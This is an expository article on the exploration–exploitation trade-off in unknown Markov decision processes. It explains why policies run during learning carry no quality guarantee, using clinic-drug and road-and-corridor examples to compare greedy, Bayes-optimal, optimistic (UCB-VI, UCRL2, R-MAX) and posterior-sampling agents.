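# Exploration and exploitation in unknown Markov decision processes, and why the policies used during learning carry no quality guarantee

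## Markov decision processes and the policies used while learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns to make decisions by acting in an environment and receiving numerical rewards. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to try actions and observe what follows. Researchers have applied the method to games, robotics, power systems and healthcare, and more recently to training large language models.

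An agent in an unfamiliar environment can act to gain information (exploration) or use what it already knows to earn reward (exploitation). These aims often conflict. For example, a new drug may be better than the standard one, but doctors can find out only by giving it to patients, some of whom may do worse as a result.

Most theory about this trade-off uses a mathematical model called a Markov decision process (MDP). *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) traces the model to Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s, which Ronald Howard and Martin Puterman later consolidated.

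### The model

An MDP describes an environment that is always in one of S states. At each step the agent observes the state and picks one of A actions. It then receives a reward, and the environment moves to a next state. Both the reward and the next state may be partly random. "Markov" means that their probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. By convention each reward lies between 0 and 1.

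In the episodic setting, the agent acts in episodes of H steps, and the environment resets after each episode. An episode might be one game or one patient's course of treatment. Rewards and transition probabilities may change from step to step within an episode, but they are the same in every episode.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The best action can depend on how many steps remain, so a policy may assign different actions to the same state at different steps. The value of a policy is the expected total reward from following it for one episode.

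To find the value, one works backwards from the end. Let V_h(s) be the expected reward from step h onwards when the agent is in state s. After the last step there is nothing left to earn, so V_{H+1}(s) = 0. For every earlier step,

V_h(s) = r_h(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P_h(s′ | s, a) · V_{h+1}(s′),

where a is the action that the policy takes in state s at step h, and r_h(s, a) is the mean reward for it. This is the Bellman equation: the reward now, plus the expected reward later. For a policy that picks actions at random, the right-hand side becomes an average over those actions. If one instead puts in whichever action makes the right-hand side largest, the same recursion gives the value of the best policy. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set out both versions and note that at least one policy without any randomness is best from every state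 at every step.

In an invented example, a patient makes three visits to a clinic (H = 3) and is either stable or unstable at each. A visit earns reward 1 if the patient is stable and 0 if not. Every patient is unstable at the first visit. The standard drug makes an unstable patient stable by the next visit with probability 0.5, and the new drug does so with probability 0.3. A stable patient stays stable with probability 0.9 on either drug.

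If the policy is to always give the standard drug, the value at the third visit is 1 for a stable patient and 0 for an unstable one. At the second visit it is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for a stable patient and 0.5 for an unstable one. At the first visit, where the patient is unstable, it is 0.5 × 1.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.2. The same calculation for the new drug gives 0.78.

The optimality gap of a policy is the value of the best policy minus its own value. We write Δ_k for the gap of the policy run in episode k. The standard drug is the best choice here, so an episode on the new drug has Δ_k = 1.2 − 0.78 = 0.42. A gap is never negative, and it never exceeds H because each reward is at most 1.

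### What the agent does not know

If the agent knew all the transition probabilities and mean rewards, it could compute the best policy from the recursion above without treating any patients. In an unknown MDP, it knows the states and actions but has to estimate the probabilities and rewards from what it observes. Papers differ slightly on what they treat as unknown. Chen and colleagues, for example, assume that the agent also knows the rewards, because the transitions are the main source of difficulty and dropping the assumption changes little.

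The agent also has to reach a state to learn about it, whereas with a simulator it could sample any state directly. It may not know in advance how to reach a given state, or whether any policy can.

The agent cannot observe the optimality gap. As *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2019) explains, the agent sees only the rewards of the episode, and their sum is a random draw whose mean is the policy's true value. The agent therefore learns very little about a policy from one episode. In the clinic example, the best policy earns no reward for one patient in four, while the worse drug earns the maximum of 2 for 27% of patients.

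### Confidence sets

Counting outcomes gives an estimate of each probability. Suppose the clinic has given the new drug to unstable patients 100 times, and 30 of them were stable at the next visit. The estimated probability is then 0.30. By Hoeffding's inequality, if the N observations are independent, the true probability lies within √(ln(2/δ) / (2N)) of the estimate with probability at least 1 − δ. For N = 100 and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.136, so the interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.44.

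If the standard drug has worked 50 times out of 100, its interval runs from 0.36 to 0.64. The intervals overlap, so the clinic cannot yet rule out that the new drug is better. Halving the margin takes four times as much data. With 1,000 observations of each drug and the same success rates, the margin falls to 0.043 and the intervals no longer overlap.

A confidence set extends this idea to the whole environment. It contains all MDPs still consistent with the data, and is built to include the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. The intervals must be wider, sometimes much wider, because they have to hold for all states and actions together, and at every time step, while the agent itself decides what to sample next. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, admit every set of next-state probabilities whose total absolute difference from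 the estimates is at most √(14 S ln(2At/δ) / N), where t is the current time step. With two states, two drugs and 100 observations at time step 400, this bound is about 1.70, while the largest possible difference is 2. The new drug's success probability could therefore still be anything from 0 to 1. Later algorithms use tighter intervals, including ones that narrow when the quantity being estimated varies little.

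### Intermediate policies

Learning in the episodic setting repeats the same few steps. For each episode k from 1 to K, the agent:

1. chooses a policy on the basis of the data from all earlier episodes;
2. runs that policy for H steps;
3. records the states, actions and rewards;
4. updates its counts and estimates.

*Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) presents a typical algorithm. For every combination of state, action and step, the algorithm stores how often the agent took that action in that state at that step, which states followed and how much reward the agent collected. It recomputes the policy after every episode. Many other algorithms do so less often, for instance only when the amount of data on some state and action has doubled.

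An intermediate policy is any policy the agent runs in the environment before learning is finished. A bad one wastes computing time in a simulator, but outside a simulator every intermediate policy affects a real patient, customer or machine.

The agent will eventually learn a good policy, but "there is no guarantee on the quality of the intermediate policies", as Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) write in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. Many intermediate policies are fine, but the usual theorems do not rule out a bad one in any particular episode. Those theorems limit either the regret, which is the sum of the optimality gaps over all episodes, or the number of episodes whose gap exceeds a chosen size (a "probably approximately correct", or PAC, bound). Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) likewise object, in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement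 Learning*, that under such measures an agent may run an arbitrarily bad policy at any finite time.

Garcelon and colleagues expect the problem to be worst at the beginning, when uncertainty is greatest and the algorithm has to try many options almost at random. It can also occur later. The 2019 paper on policy certificates describes sharp drops in performance as common, for example when the agent starts to explore a new part of the state space. A run of good episodes therefore does not guarantee that the next one will be good.

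### The current policy, the returned policy and the average

Claims that an algorithm "learns a near-optimal policy" can refer to different things, and it is easy to read one as another.

Some guarantees concern the policy that the algorithm returns when learning stops. Steier's survey defines a PAC guarantee as one under which, after a set number of episodes and with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm outputs a policy whose value is within ε of the best. The definition places no requirement on the policies used before then, so an algorithm could run poor policies for thousands of episodes to collect data and still satisfy it. Jaksch and colleagues distinguish their work from this kind of research because they measure the reward that the agent collects while it is learning.

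Other guarantees concern the average over all the policies run. Suppose the clinic treats 1,000 patients, 100 of them with the new drug throughout and the rest with the standard one. The average optimality gap is 0.042, but the gap for those 100 patients is ten times as large. The average also doesn't show when they were treated, which could be first or last.

If the average gap is small, the algorithm can return a policy with a guarantee by picking one of its K past policies at random. The expected gap of this pick equals the average gap, and *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) uses this to show that the returned policy is near-optimal with probability at least 2/3. In the clinic, the random pick would be the best policy nine times out of ten. The step is sound, but it happens after learning, so it doesn't help the patients already treated.

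*Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (2019) writes the average policy as (1/K) Σ π_k, where π_k is the policy run in episode k. For the value of this policy to equal the average value of the K policies, the agent has to draw one of them at random at the start of an episode and follow it to the end. Averaging the action probabilities in each state gives a different policy, which can be worse. Suppose an episode has two steps and gives a reward only if the agent goes in the same direction twice. "Always left" and "always right" both get the full reward, and so does tossing a coin to choose between them before the episode starts. Averaging their action probabilities gives an agent that tosses a coin at every step, and it gets the reward only half the time.

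An operator usually wants to deploy one policy, not a random mixture of old ones. In *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) study problems in which the agent must also respect safety or resource limits. They point out that a common family of methods for such problems can oscillate from one policy to the next. Performance averaged over training may then look good on both reward and safety even though the final policy fails on one or the other.

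### The continuing setting

Some environments never reset. A power grid, for example, does not return to a starting state every evening. In the continuing setting there are no episodes, and the measure of a policy is its gain, the long-run average reward per step:

gain = lim_{T→∞} (1/T) · E[r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T].

If the clinic treated a single patient indefinitely, the patient would be stable at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 83% of visits on the standard drug and 75% of visits on the new one. These shares are the gains of the two policies.

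Without resets, the effects of a mistake can last much longer. In an episode, a bad action can lose at most the reward from the remaining steps. In the continuing setting, it can take the agent into what Jaksch and colleagues call a "bad part" of the MDP, and the agent then has to find its own way out. They measure how hard this can be by the diameter D, which is the expected number of steps the quickest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the worst pair of states. In the clinic, D is 10 because a stable patient relapses after ten visits on average. If the agent can never leave some state, D is infinite.

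Theorems for this setting usually exclude such cases by assumption. Zamir, Zurek and Chen explain in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) that useful regret bounds against the best gain need such an assumption, for example that the MDP is communicating, meaning that D is finite. A weaker condition also allows states that the agent eventually leaves for good, whatever it does. Garcelon and colleagues make the stronger assumption that every policy reaches every state from every other in finite expected time. An environment in which one wrong action does permanent damage meets neither their assumption nor the communicating condition. Zamir and colleagues add that researchers understand the continuing setting much less well than the episodic one.

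The word "episode" has another meaning in some of this literature. In the algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues, an episode is a period during which the policy stays the same. Its length depends on the data, and nothing resets when it ends.

Gain is also a rough guide to performance during learning. It is the average reward over an infinite horizon, so the rewards from the first million steps have no effect on it. Garcelon and colleagues warn that the reward an agent collects over a limited period, starting from its current state, may be very far from what its policy's gain suggests.

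## Why learning costs reward

An agent that explores too little may never find the best behaviour, and one that explores too much may not earn a good reward in reasonable time, as Kearns and Singh explain in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002).

### A road and a corridor

An episode has three steps, and at each step the agent can go left or right. Going left at the first step puts it on a familiar road, which gives a reward of 0.6 at the end of the episode. Going right takes it into a corridor it has never tried. If it goes right at all three steps, it reaches the end of the corridor and receives a reward of 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. If it turns left inside the corridor, it receives no reward.

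The agent knows this layout but not q. The value of q is 0.9 in world A and 0.1 in world B. Before the first episode, the agent considers the two worlds equally likely.

In world A the corridor is the best policy, with a value of 0.9, so every episode on the road has an optimality gap of 0.3. In world B the road is best, and every episode in the corridor has a gap of 0.5. The agent therefore loses reward in one of the worlds, whichever policy it runs first.

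A greedy agent always picks what looks best on current information. It expects 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 from the corridor and 0.6 from the road, so it takes the road. Taking the road gives it no information about q, so it faces the same comparison in every later episode and never tries the corridor. Over 100 episodes it earns 60, although in world A it could have earned 90.

Now suppose the agent tries the corridor once and then commits to whichever option looks better. By Bayes' rule, a success raises the probability of world A from 0.5 to 0.9, and a failure lowers it to 0.1. After a success the agent expects 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 from the corridor and stays with it. After a failure it expects only 0.18 and goes back to the road. Success and failure are equally likely at first, so the average total is

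0.5 + 99 × (0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 70.8.

The try lowers expected reward by 0.1 in the first episode and raises it by 10.9 over the other 99. In world B, though, this agent averages only 54.6 and would have averaged more if it had never tried.

Researchers noticed the weakness of greedy learning early. Duff and Barto's *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* cites a 1965 report on agents that plan as if their current estimates were correct. If a very good policy looks bad at first, such an agent may never collect the data that would show that the policy is good.

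An agent that keeps acting can still get stuck if its actions are uninformative. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, study a seller who doesn't know which of two demand curves is true. In one example, a customer buys at price p with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under the first curve and 0.8 − 0.3p under the second. The best price is about 0.78 under the first curve and 1.33 under the second. At a price of 1, both curves give a 50% chance of a sale, so the seller learns nothing from the outcome about which is true. If the seller gives the second curve a probability of two-thirds, a price of 1 maximises the expected revenue from the next customer. A seller who considers only the next customer will then charge 1 forever, even though it is the wrong price under either curve.

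### Bandits and MDPs

The simplest setting for this trade-off is the bandit problem, which takes its name from slot machines. It has one state and several actions, and each action gives its reward immediately. In Duff and Barto's example, a player has two biased coins and twenty flips, and tries to get as many heads as possible. The player can choose either coin for each flip, and has to decide how often to flip the one that currently looks worse.

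The calculation above treated a whole episode as a single choice between road and corridor, which makes it a bandit problem with two options. This works because the agent knows the layout. An unknown MDP is harder than a bandit because an action not only yields a reward but also causes a transition with unknown probabilities, as Auer points out in *The exploration/exploitation dilemma in Markov decision problems*.

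The agent can learn about q only at the end of the corridor, so the first two moves to the right bring neither reward nor information about q. Each action also changes what the agent can try next. If it goes left, it can't try the corridor until the next episode.

An agent that doesn't know the layout might explore by acting at random. With two equally likely actions, it completes the three-step corridor with probability 1/2³, or once in 8 episodes on average. For a 20-step corridor, the probability is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. In the three-step version, a fully random policy is also worse than taking the road in both worlds, with a value of 0.41 in world A and 0.31 in world B.

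A common compromise is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the one that looks best. This can make long corridors even harder to complete. If ε is 0.1 and the agent estimates that left is better in every state, it goes right with probability 0.05 at each step and completes the three-step corridor once in 8,000 episodes on average.

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes a test of this kind called "deep sea". The agent moves through an N × N grid and finds the reward only if it goes right at every step. The action that moves it right varies from state to state, so repeating one action doesn't help. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) reports that a plain actor-critic algorithm, which learns a policy alongside estimates of value, could not solve grids deeper than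 about 14 within 100,000 episodes. For an algorithm that accounted for its own uncertainty, the number of episodes needed grew roughly with the square of the depth. At depth 250, it reached the goal in 99 of 100 runs, each a million episodes long. The exponential growth in episodes therefore comes from the way the agent explores, since the task itself can be learned much faster.

Another standard test, RiverSwim, adds a small reward that is easy to reach and makes the path to the large reward unreliable. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) describes a version in which the agent swims in a river with six positions. Going left at the left end gives a reward of 5 each time, or 1,000 over an episode of 200 steps. Going right at the right end gives 10,000, but the agent has to swim against the current to get there, with no reward on the way.

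In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) use the term "deep exploration" for methods that consider how an action affects later opportunities to learn. Such a method can accept several steps of losses to reach an informative observation. A method that explores only when the very next observation is informative will not accept those losses, and they warn that methods of this type can take exponentially long to learn or fail to learn at all.

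### Planning over beliefs

The question of how much to explore has an exact answer if the agent can put a probability on each possible world. Bellman and Kalaba (1959), in *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes—I*, had the central idea of adding what the agent knows to the description of its state. Their enlarged state consists of a physical state and an "information pattern", a probability distribution that the agent updates after each observation. Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, calls the resulting model a Bayes-adaptive MDP.

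The agent knows how this larger MDP works even though it doesn't know the original one. Its belief b gives a probability for every next state, and Bayes' rule then gives the next belief b′. It can therefore plan with the Bellman equation, which Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, write for known rewards essentially as

V_h(s, b) = max_a [ r(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a, b) · V_{h+1}(s′, b′) ].

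Here P(s′ | s, a, b) is the transition probability averaged over the possible worlds, each weighted by its probability under b. The horizon covers all of the agent's actions, including those in later episodes, so the value of an action includes the later reward the agent can expect from using what it learns by taking that action. A policy that attains the maximum is Bayes-optimal.

In the road-and-corridor example, let b be the probability of world A and n the number of episodes left. The corridor pays with probability p = 0.1 + 0.8b, and the equation becomes

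V_n(b) = max { 0.6 + V_{n−1}(b), p + p · V_{n−1}(b⁺) + (1 − p) · V_{n−1}(b⁻) },

where b⁺ and b⁻ are the beliefs after a success and a failure. The first term is the road and the second is the corridor.

With one episode left and b = 0.5, the road is better because its expected reward is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the corridor. With two episodes left, taking the road twice gives 1.2. Trying the corridor first gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.21, so it is already worth trying. With 100 episodes, the Bayes-optimal agent keeps using the corridor until failures outnumber successes by two, and takes the road from then on. When fewer than about 20 episodes remain, it switches to the road as soon as failures outnumber successes by one.

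The table gives average total rewards over 100 episodes.

| Agent | World A | World B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the road | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Always takes the corridor | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Tries the corridor once, then commits | 87.0 | 54.6 | 70.8 |
| Bayes-optimal | 89.6 | 58.8 | 74.2 |
| Knows the world from the start | 90 | 60 | 75 |

As *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains, the Bayes-optimal agent values a reduction in uncertainty only for the future reward it may bring. It leaves parts of the environment unexplored if knowing them would not improve its decisions.

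### Why the exact solution is rarely available

The example is easy to solve because only one number is unknown and the belief depends only on the number of successes minus the number of failures. Most problems have far more possible beliefs. With two states and two actions, each step can go four ways (two actions, two next states), so 20 steps allow 4²⁰ histories, or about a trillion. Duff and Barto note that the number of combined states and beliefs to examine grows exponentially with the horizon.

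Many histories lead to the same belief, because often only how many times each transition occurred matters. Merging these histories helps, but there is still one count for every combination of state, action and next state, which makes 400 counts for ten states and four actions. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) describes the exact solution as intractable even for tiny state spaces, because the set of beliefs is continuous or potentially unbounded and each transition requires an average over all possible models.

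Finding the best plan can still be hard when the agent has only a short list of possible environments. *MOMDPs*, a paper on managing endangered species, shows that when an agent knows the true environment is one of a fixed set of models, finding the best plan over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. This means the problem is as hard as any that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. No known algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time.

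Bandits are an exception. If the options are independent and the agent discounts future rewards at a constant rate, it can compute a number called the Gittins index for each option separately and choose the option with the highest index. The index accounts for both the expected reward and the value of learning more. Kolter and Ng point out that the method doesn't extend to MDPs with several states.

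For larger problems, researchers approximate the exact solution. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012), the agent draws one MDP at random from its current beliefs and simulates a possible future in it. The agent repeats this many times, averages the results in a tree of possible futures and takes the action with the highest estimate. The estimates approach the exact solution as the number of simulations grows. On a standard maze problem, the method earned an average of 965, compared with 818 for the best earlier method in the paper's comparison.

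*EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) still describes exact planning as typically intractable. Its algorithm holds the belief fixed during planning and rewards the agent for visiting uncertain parts of the environment. Other algorithms replace planning over beliefs with simpler rules, such as optimism or acting on a randomly drawn model.

### What the Bayes-optimal agent still loses

Even with unlimited computing power, an agent would lose reward while learning. Guez and colleagues note that the Bayes-optimal policy can't be expected to earn more than the best policy for a known model. The two policies earn the same only in special cases, such as when the agent was certain of the true model from the start.

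In world B, the Bayes-optimal agent uses the corridor at least twice and 2.5 times on average, with an optimality gap of 0.5 each time. It starts with the corridor even though the road has a higher expected reward in the first episode. In world A, the agent usually does well, but in about one run in 81 the failures come to outnumber the successes by two. The agent then takes the road in all remaining episodes, with a gap of 0.3 in each.

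More time doesn't necessarily correct such an error. Kolter and Ng conclude that a Bayes-optimal agent may never find the best policy, and their proof uses a similar choice between a known reward and an uncertain one with a slightly higher mean. Harrison and colleagues credit the economist Michael Rothschild (1974) with showing the same effect in pricing, where a seller who discounts future profits and follows the optimal policy may never learn the true demand. After some bad luck, the expected benefit of another experiment can be smaller than its cost, so the seller is right to stop, given their beliefs.

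Those beliefs depend on the prior, the probabilities the agent starts with. If the prior gives world A a probability of 1%, the expected gain from trying the corridor over 100 episodes is smaller than the expected loss, so the Bayes-optimal agent takes the road every time. If the true world is A, the agent loses 30 in total and never sees evidence that its prior was misleading.

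## How standard algorithms choose the next policy

Exact planning over beliefs is too expensive for most problems, so standard algorithms choose each policy by a simpler rule.

### Random perturbation

An ε-greedy agent sometimes acts at random and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q(s, a), its estimate of the total reward it can still earn if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. After each step, it adjusts the estimate to fit what happened. Boltzmann exploration instead picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), so it tries actions with lower estimates less often. A higher temperature τ makes the choice more random.

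The policy in each episode is therefore the agent's current best guess with random deviations. If ε is 0.1 and an episode has 20 steps, 88% of episodes contain at least one random choice. When an ε-greedy agent chooses at random, it is as likely to pick an action that has failed a thousand times as one it has never tried. In world B of the road-and-corridor example, the agent would still enter the corridor in one episode in 20 after learning that the road is better. Its optimality gap would stay at about 0.026 unless the agent reduced ε.

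These methods can eventually find the best policy, but they can take exponential time, as in the long corridors above. *The many faces of optimism* (Szita and Lőrincz, 2008) tested ε-greedy agents in a 50 × 50 maze with a reward of 1,000 in the far corner and rewards of 500 in two others. None of 20 runs learned a policy within 5% of the best with ε = 0.2, and four did with ε = 0.4. An optimistic algorithm succeeded in all 20 runs.

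### E3 and R-MAX

E3 ("Explicit Explore or Exploit") and its successor R-MAX were the first algorithms with a proof that they find near-optimal policies in polynomial time. Both divide the states into known and unknown ones. A state becomes known once the agent has tried every action there a set number of times. In E3, which Kearns and Singh designed for an agent that never resets, the agent proceeds as follows:

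1. In an unknown state, it takes the action it has tried least often there.
2. On reaching a known state, it builds a model of the known states and merges all the others into a single state that it can't leave.
3. It computes the plan that earns the most reward over the next T steps, counting the merged state as worth nothing.
4. If that plan is close to the best achievable return, the agent runs it. Otherwise it runs the plan most likely to reach an unknown state within T steps.

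One of the two plans always works. Suppose the best policy earns 5 on average over the next T steps, and the best plan within the known states earns 4. The extra 1 must come from runs that visit unknown states. If no run can earn more than 10, the best policy must visit an unknown state in at least one run in ten. The agent can therefore find a plan that reaches an unknown state with probability at least 0.1.

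When exploring, the agent plans only to reach an unknown state and ignores everything it knows about real rewards. It may therefore cross well-understood states where it knows it will earn nothing. Exploration can also take very long if the agent follows the theory literally. With 10 states, 10-step plans, rewards of at most 1 and an accuracy of 0.1, Kearns and Singh's formula requires about a trillion tries of each action before a state counts as known, leaving aside constant factors.

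R-MAX needs only one plan. Its model initially assumes that every action leads to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward forever. When a state becomes known, the agent replaces this assumption with its estimates for that state. The agent always follows the best plan in the model, which either performs well in the real environment or leads to an unknown state. At the start, all actions look equally good, so the first policy is arbitrary.

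R-MAX does not use the results from a state until that state becomes known. If the threshold is 50 tries, the agent in world B goes down the corridor 50 times and loses 25, even if the first 49 tries all fail. Szita and Lőrincz compared the algorithms on a task with six slot machines, whose winning probabilities ranged from 1 to 0.01. Over 5,000 steps, E3 earned 1.6 million, R-MAX earned 2.8 million, and their own algorithm, which updates its model after every visit, earned 10.0 million. The difference was small on RiverSwim, where E3 and R-MAX each earned 3.0 million and the new algorithm earned 3.2 million.

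### Optimism over a set of MDPs

An optimistic agent runs the policy that would be best if the environment were as favourable as the data allow. UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm by Jaksch, Ortner and Auer for the continuing setting, builds a confidence set of MDPs, searches for the policy and the MDP in the set that together give the highest gain, and runs that policy until it has collected enough new data to plan again.

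While the confidence set is wide, the data have little influence on the choice. In the clinic example, after 100 observations of each drug, either drug's success probability could still be anywhere between 0 and 1. UCRL2 would plan as if both drugs always worked, so it would not favor the better one.

Searching over policies and MDPs together is computationally awkward. In *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Neu and Pike-Burke (2020) proved that, for episodic problems, an equivalent method is to use a single estimated MDP and add a bonus to the value of each action. The bonus is the largest increase in expected later reward, relative to the estimate, that any transition probabilities in the confidence set would give. Suppose the clinic estimates that the new drug works with probability 0.30, and the confidence set allows values up to 0.44. At the second visit,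 the later reward is 1 higher if the patient becomes stable, so the bonus is (0.44 − 0.30) × 1 = 0.14.

### UCB-VI step by step

UCB-VI (upper confidence bound value iteration) works with bonuses from the start. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, present it for episodes in which the rewards are known and the transition probabilities are the same at every step. Before each episode, the agent:

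1. counts how often it has taken action a in state s, N(s, a), and how often state s′ followed, N(s, a, s′);
2. estimates the transition probabilities as P̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a);
3. computes a bonus b(s, a) that shrinks as N(s, a) grows;
4. works backwards from V_{H+1}(s) = 0, using

   Q_h(s, a) = min { H, r(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P̂(s′ | s, a) · V_{h+1}(s′) + b(s, a) }

   and V_h(s) = max_a Q_h(s, a), with Q_h(s, a) = H for any action it has never tried in s.

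During the episode, the algorithm takes the action with the highest Q_h in each state it reaches. It does not explore at random. If two actions tie, it may pick either.

The recursion is the Bellman equation with a bonus added at every step, so a large bonus far from the start raises the value of every state on the way there. An agent that has tried the corridor twice may give the corridor's last step an upper estimate of 0.97. The two earlier steps then get the same value, because the agent knows where they lead. The agent goes right at the first step because 0.97 exceeds the 0.6 from the road.

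The simplest bonus in the paper is

b(s, a) = 7HL / √N(s, a), with L = ln(5SAHK/δ).

For a clinic with 1,000 patients and δ = 0.05, L is 14.0 and the bonus is 294/√N. The bonus falls below the maximum value of 3 only after about 9,600 observations of a drug in one state, but 1,000 patients make only 3,000 visits in all. So every estimate would stay at the cap of 3, and the choice of drug would be arbitrary for every patient.

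A second version of the algorithm uses a bonus that depends on how much the estimated value varies between possible next states. When nearly all next states are equally good, errors in their estimated probabilities matter little, so the main part of the bonus can be small. This also improves the regret bound, because the variances of the next-state values over an episode add up to the variance of the total reward, which is at most H². The uncertainty therefore grows over the episode in proportion to √H instead of H.

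### Why optimism works

The proof first shows that the optimistic values are never too low. This is trivially true after the last step, where all values are 0. Suppose it is true at step h + 1. If the bonus is at least as large as the error that P̂ causes in the expected value of the next state, then for the best action a at step h

r + Σ P̂ · V_{h+1} + b ≥ r + Σ P̂ · V*_{h+1} + b ≥ r + Σ P · V*_{h+1} = V*_h,

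where V* is the true value of the best policy. The first inequality holds because V_{h+1} is at least V*_{h+1}, and the second because the bonus covers the error. So the optimistic value at step h is high enough too. With suitable bonuses, this holds in all episodes together with probability at least 1 − δ.

Now let π_k be the policy in episode k. Its optimality gap satisfies

Δ_k = V* − V^{π_k} ≤ V_optimistic − V^{π_k}.

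The right-hand side is the amount by which the agent overestimates its own policy. If the gap is large, the overestimate is too, and it must come from states and actions that the policy is likely to visit. Running a poor policy therefore produces data where the model is wrong, and the bonuses there shrink.

The bonuses shrink as the agent revisits state-action pairs, which limits its total regret. The sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N is at most 2√N. Over the agent's HK steps, the sum of 1/√N(s, a) is largest when the agent spreads its visits evenly over the SA pairs, which makes the sum about 2√(SAHK). Multiplying by the factor H in the bonus gives regret of order H√(SAHK), apart from logarithms and terms that matter less as K grows. The average gap per episode therefore falls in proportion to 1/√K.

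### The corridor in world B

An optimistic agent knows that the road is worth 0.6. After n tries of the corridor, it adds a bonus of √(ln(20)/(2n)) to the observed success rate to get an upper estimate. By Hoeffding's inequality, for any fixed n, the true rate exceeds this estimate with probability at most 5%. The agent always takes the corridor on the first try, then keeps taking it as long as the upper estimate is above 0.6.

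In world B the true success rate is 0.1. The table shows what happens if the observed rate is also 0.1 throughout.

| Tries so far | Bonus | Upper estimate | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 1 (the maximum) | Corridor |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.97 | Corridor |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.81 | Corridor |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.71 | Corridor |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.65 | Corridor |
| 6 | 0.50 | just under 0.60 | Road |

The agent tries the corridor six times and loses 0.5 each time, or 3.0 in all. In real runs the observed rate varies. With probability 59%, the first five tries all fail and the agent then leaves, but a success during those tries keeps it there longer. The average is just under seven tries.

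After the first try, the agent stays in the corridor only while the bonus is at least as large as the optimality gap of 0.5. Smaller gaps take longer to detect. If the true and observed rates were 0.5, the gap would be 0.1, and the agent would need 150 tries to detect it and lose 15.0 in total.

An optimistic agent chooses by the upper estimate alone and ignores how bad an option might be. After five tries, it still takes the corridor because it can't yet exclude a value of 0.65, even though its best guess for the corridor is 0.1, far below the road's 0.6. It would also choose an option whose value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.66 over one whose value is between 0.55 and 0.65. It selects policies because they might be good, and an untried policy might be very good or very bad because the agent has little data on it.

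The optimistic agent is more persistent than the Bayes-optimal one, which left the corridor after 2.5 tries on average in world B. Its persistence also means it rarely gives up on a good option. In world A, its chance of abandoning the corridor is about one in 100,000, compared with one in 81 for the Bayes-optimal agent. Once it leaves, it doesn't return, because its estimate for the corridor stays the same. Many algorithms use a bonus that also grows slowly with time, so they can return to the corridor later.

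### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling starts from a prior over possible MDPs. Before each episode, the agent updates this distribution by Bayes' rule, samples one MDP from it, computes the best policy for that MDP and follows it for the whole episode. Because it keeps to one sampled MDP, the agent can reach the end of a long corridor, which an agent that randomises at every step rarely does.

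The agent runs each policy with a probability equal to its belief that the policy is the best. In the road-and-corridor example, it takes the corridor in the first episode with probability 0.5. This probability falls to 0.1 after one failure and to 1/82 after two. It never reaches zero, so in world B the agent can still take the corridor in a late episode. In world A, it can make the opposite mistake and take the road.

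Osband and Van Roy (2017), in *On Optimistic versus Randomized Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that posterior sampling learns faster than the usual optimistic algorithms, which overstate uncertainty. Suppose a route has 100 steps, and the agent's uncertainty about each step's mean reward is independent, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The standard deviation of the total is 0.1, because variances add. An algorithm that adds up a bonus for each step in effect adds the standard deviations and gets 1.0. It may then explore a route that has almost no chance of being the best. In a simulated variant of RiverSwim, posterior sampling learned much faster than UCRL2.

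Posterior sampling has weaker guarantees in one respect. As Azar and colleagues note, the early results bound only the regret averaged over environments drawn from the prior, so they don't cover an agent whose prior is misleading. Variants that draw several MDPs and act on the most favourable values have bounds that hold for every environment, but these variants are again a form of optimism.

### Reward-free exploration

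Designers often change a reward function several times before an agent behaves as they want. In reward-free exploration, the agent first collects data without seeing any reward, and must then compute a near-optimal policy for any given reward function from those data alone.

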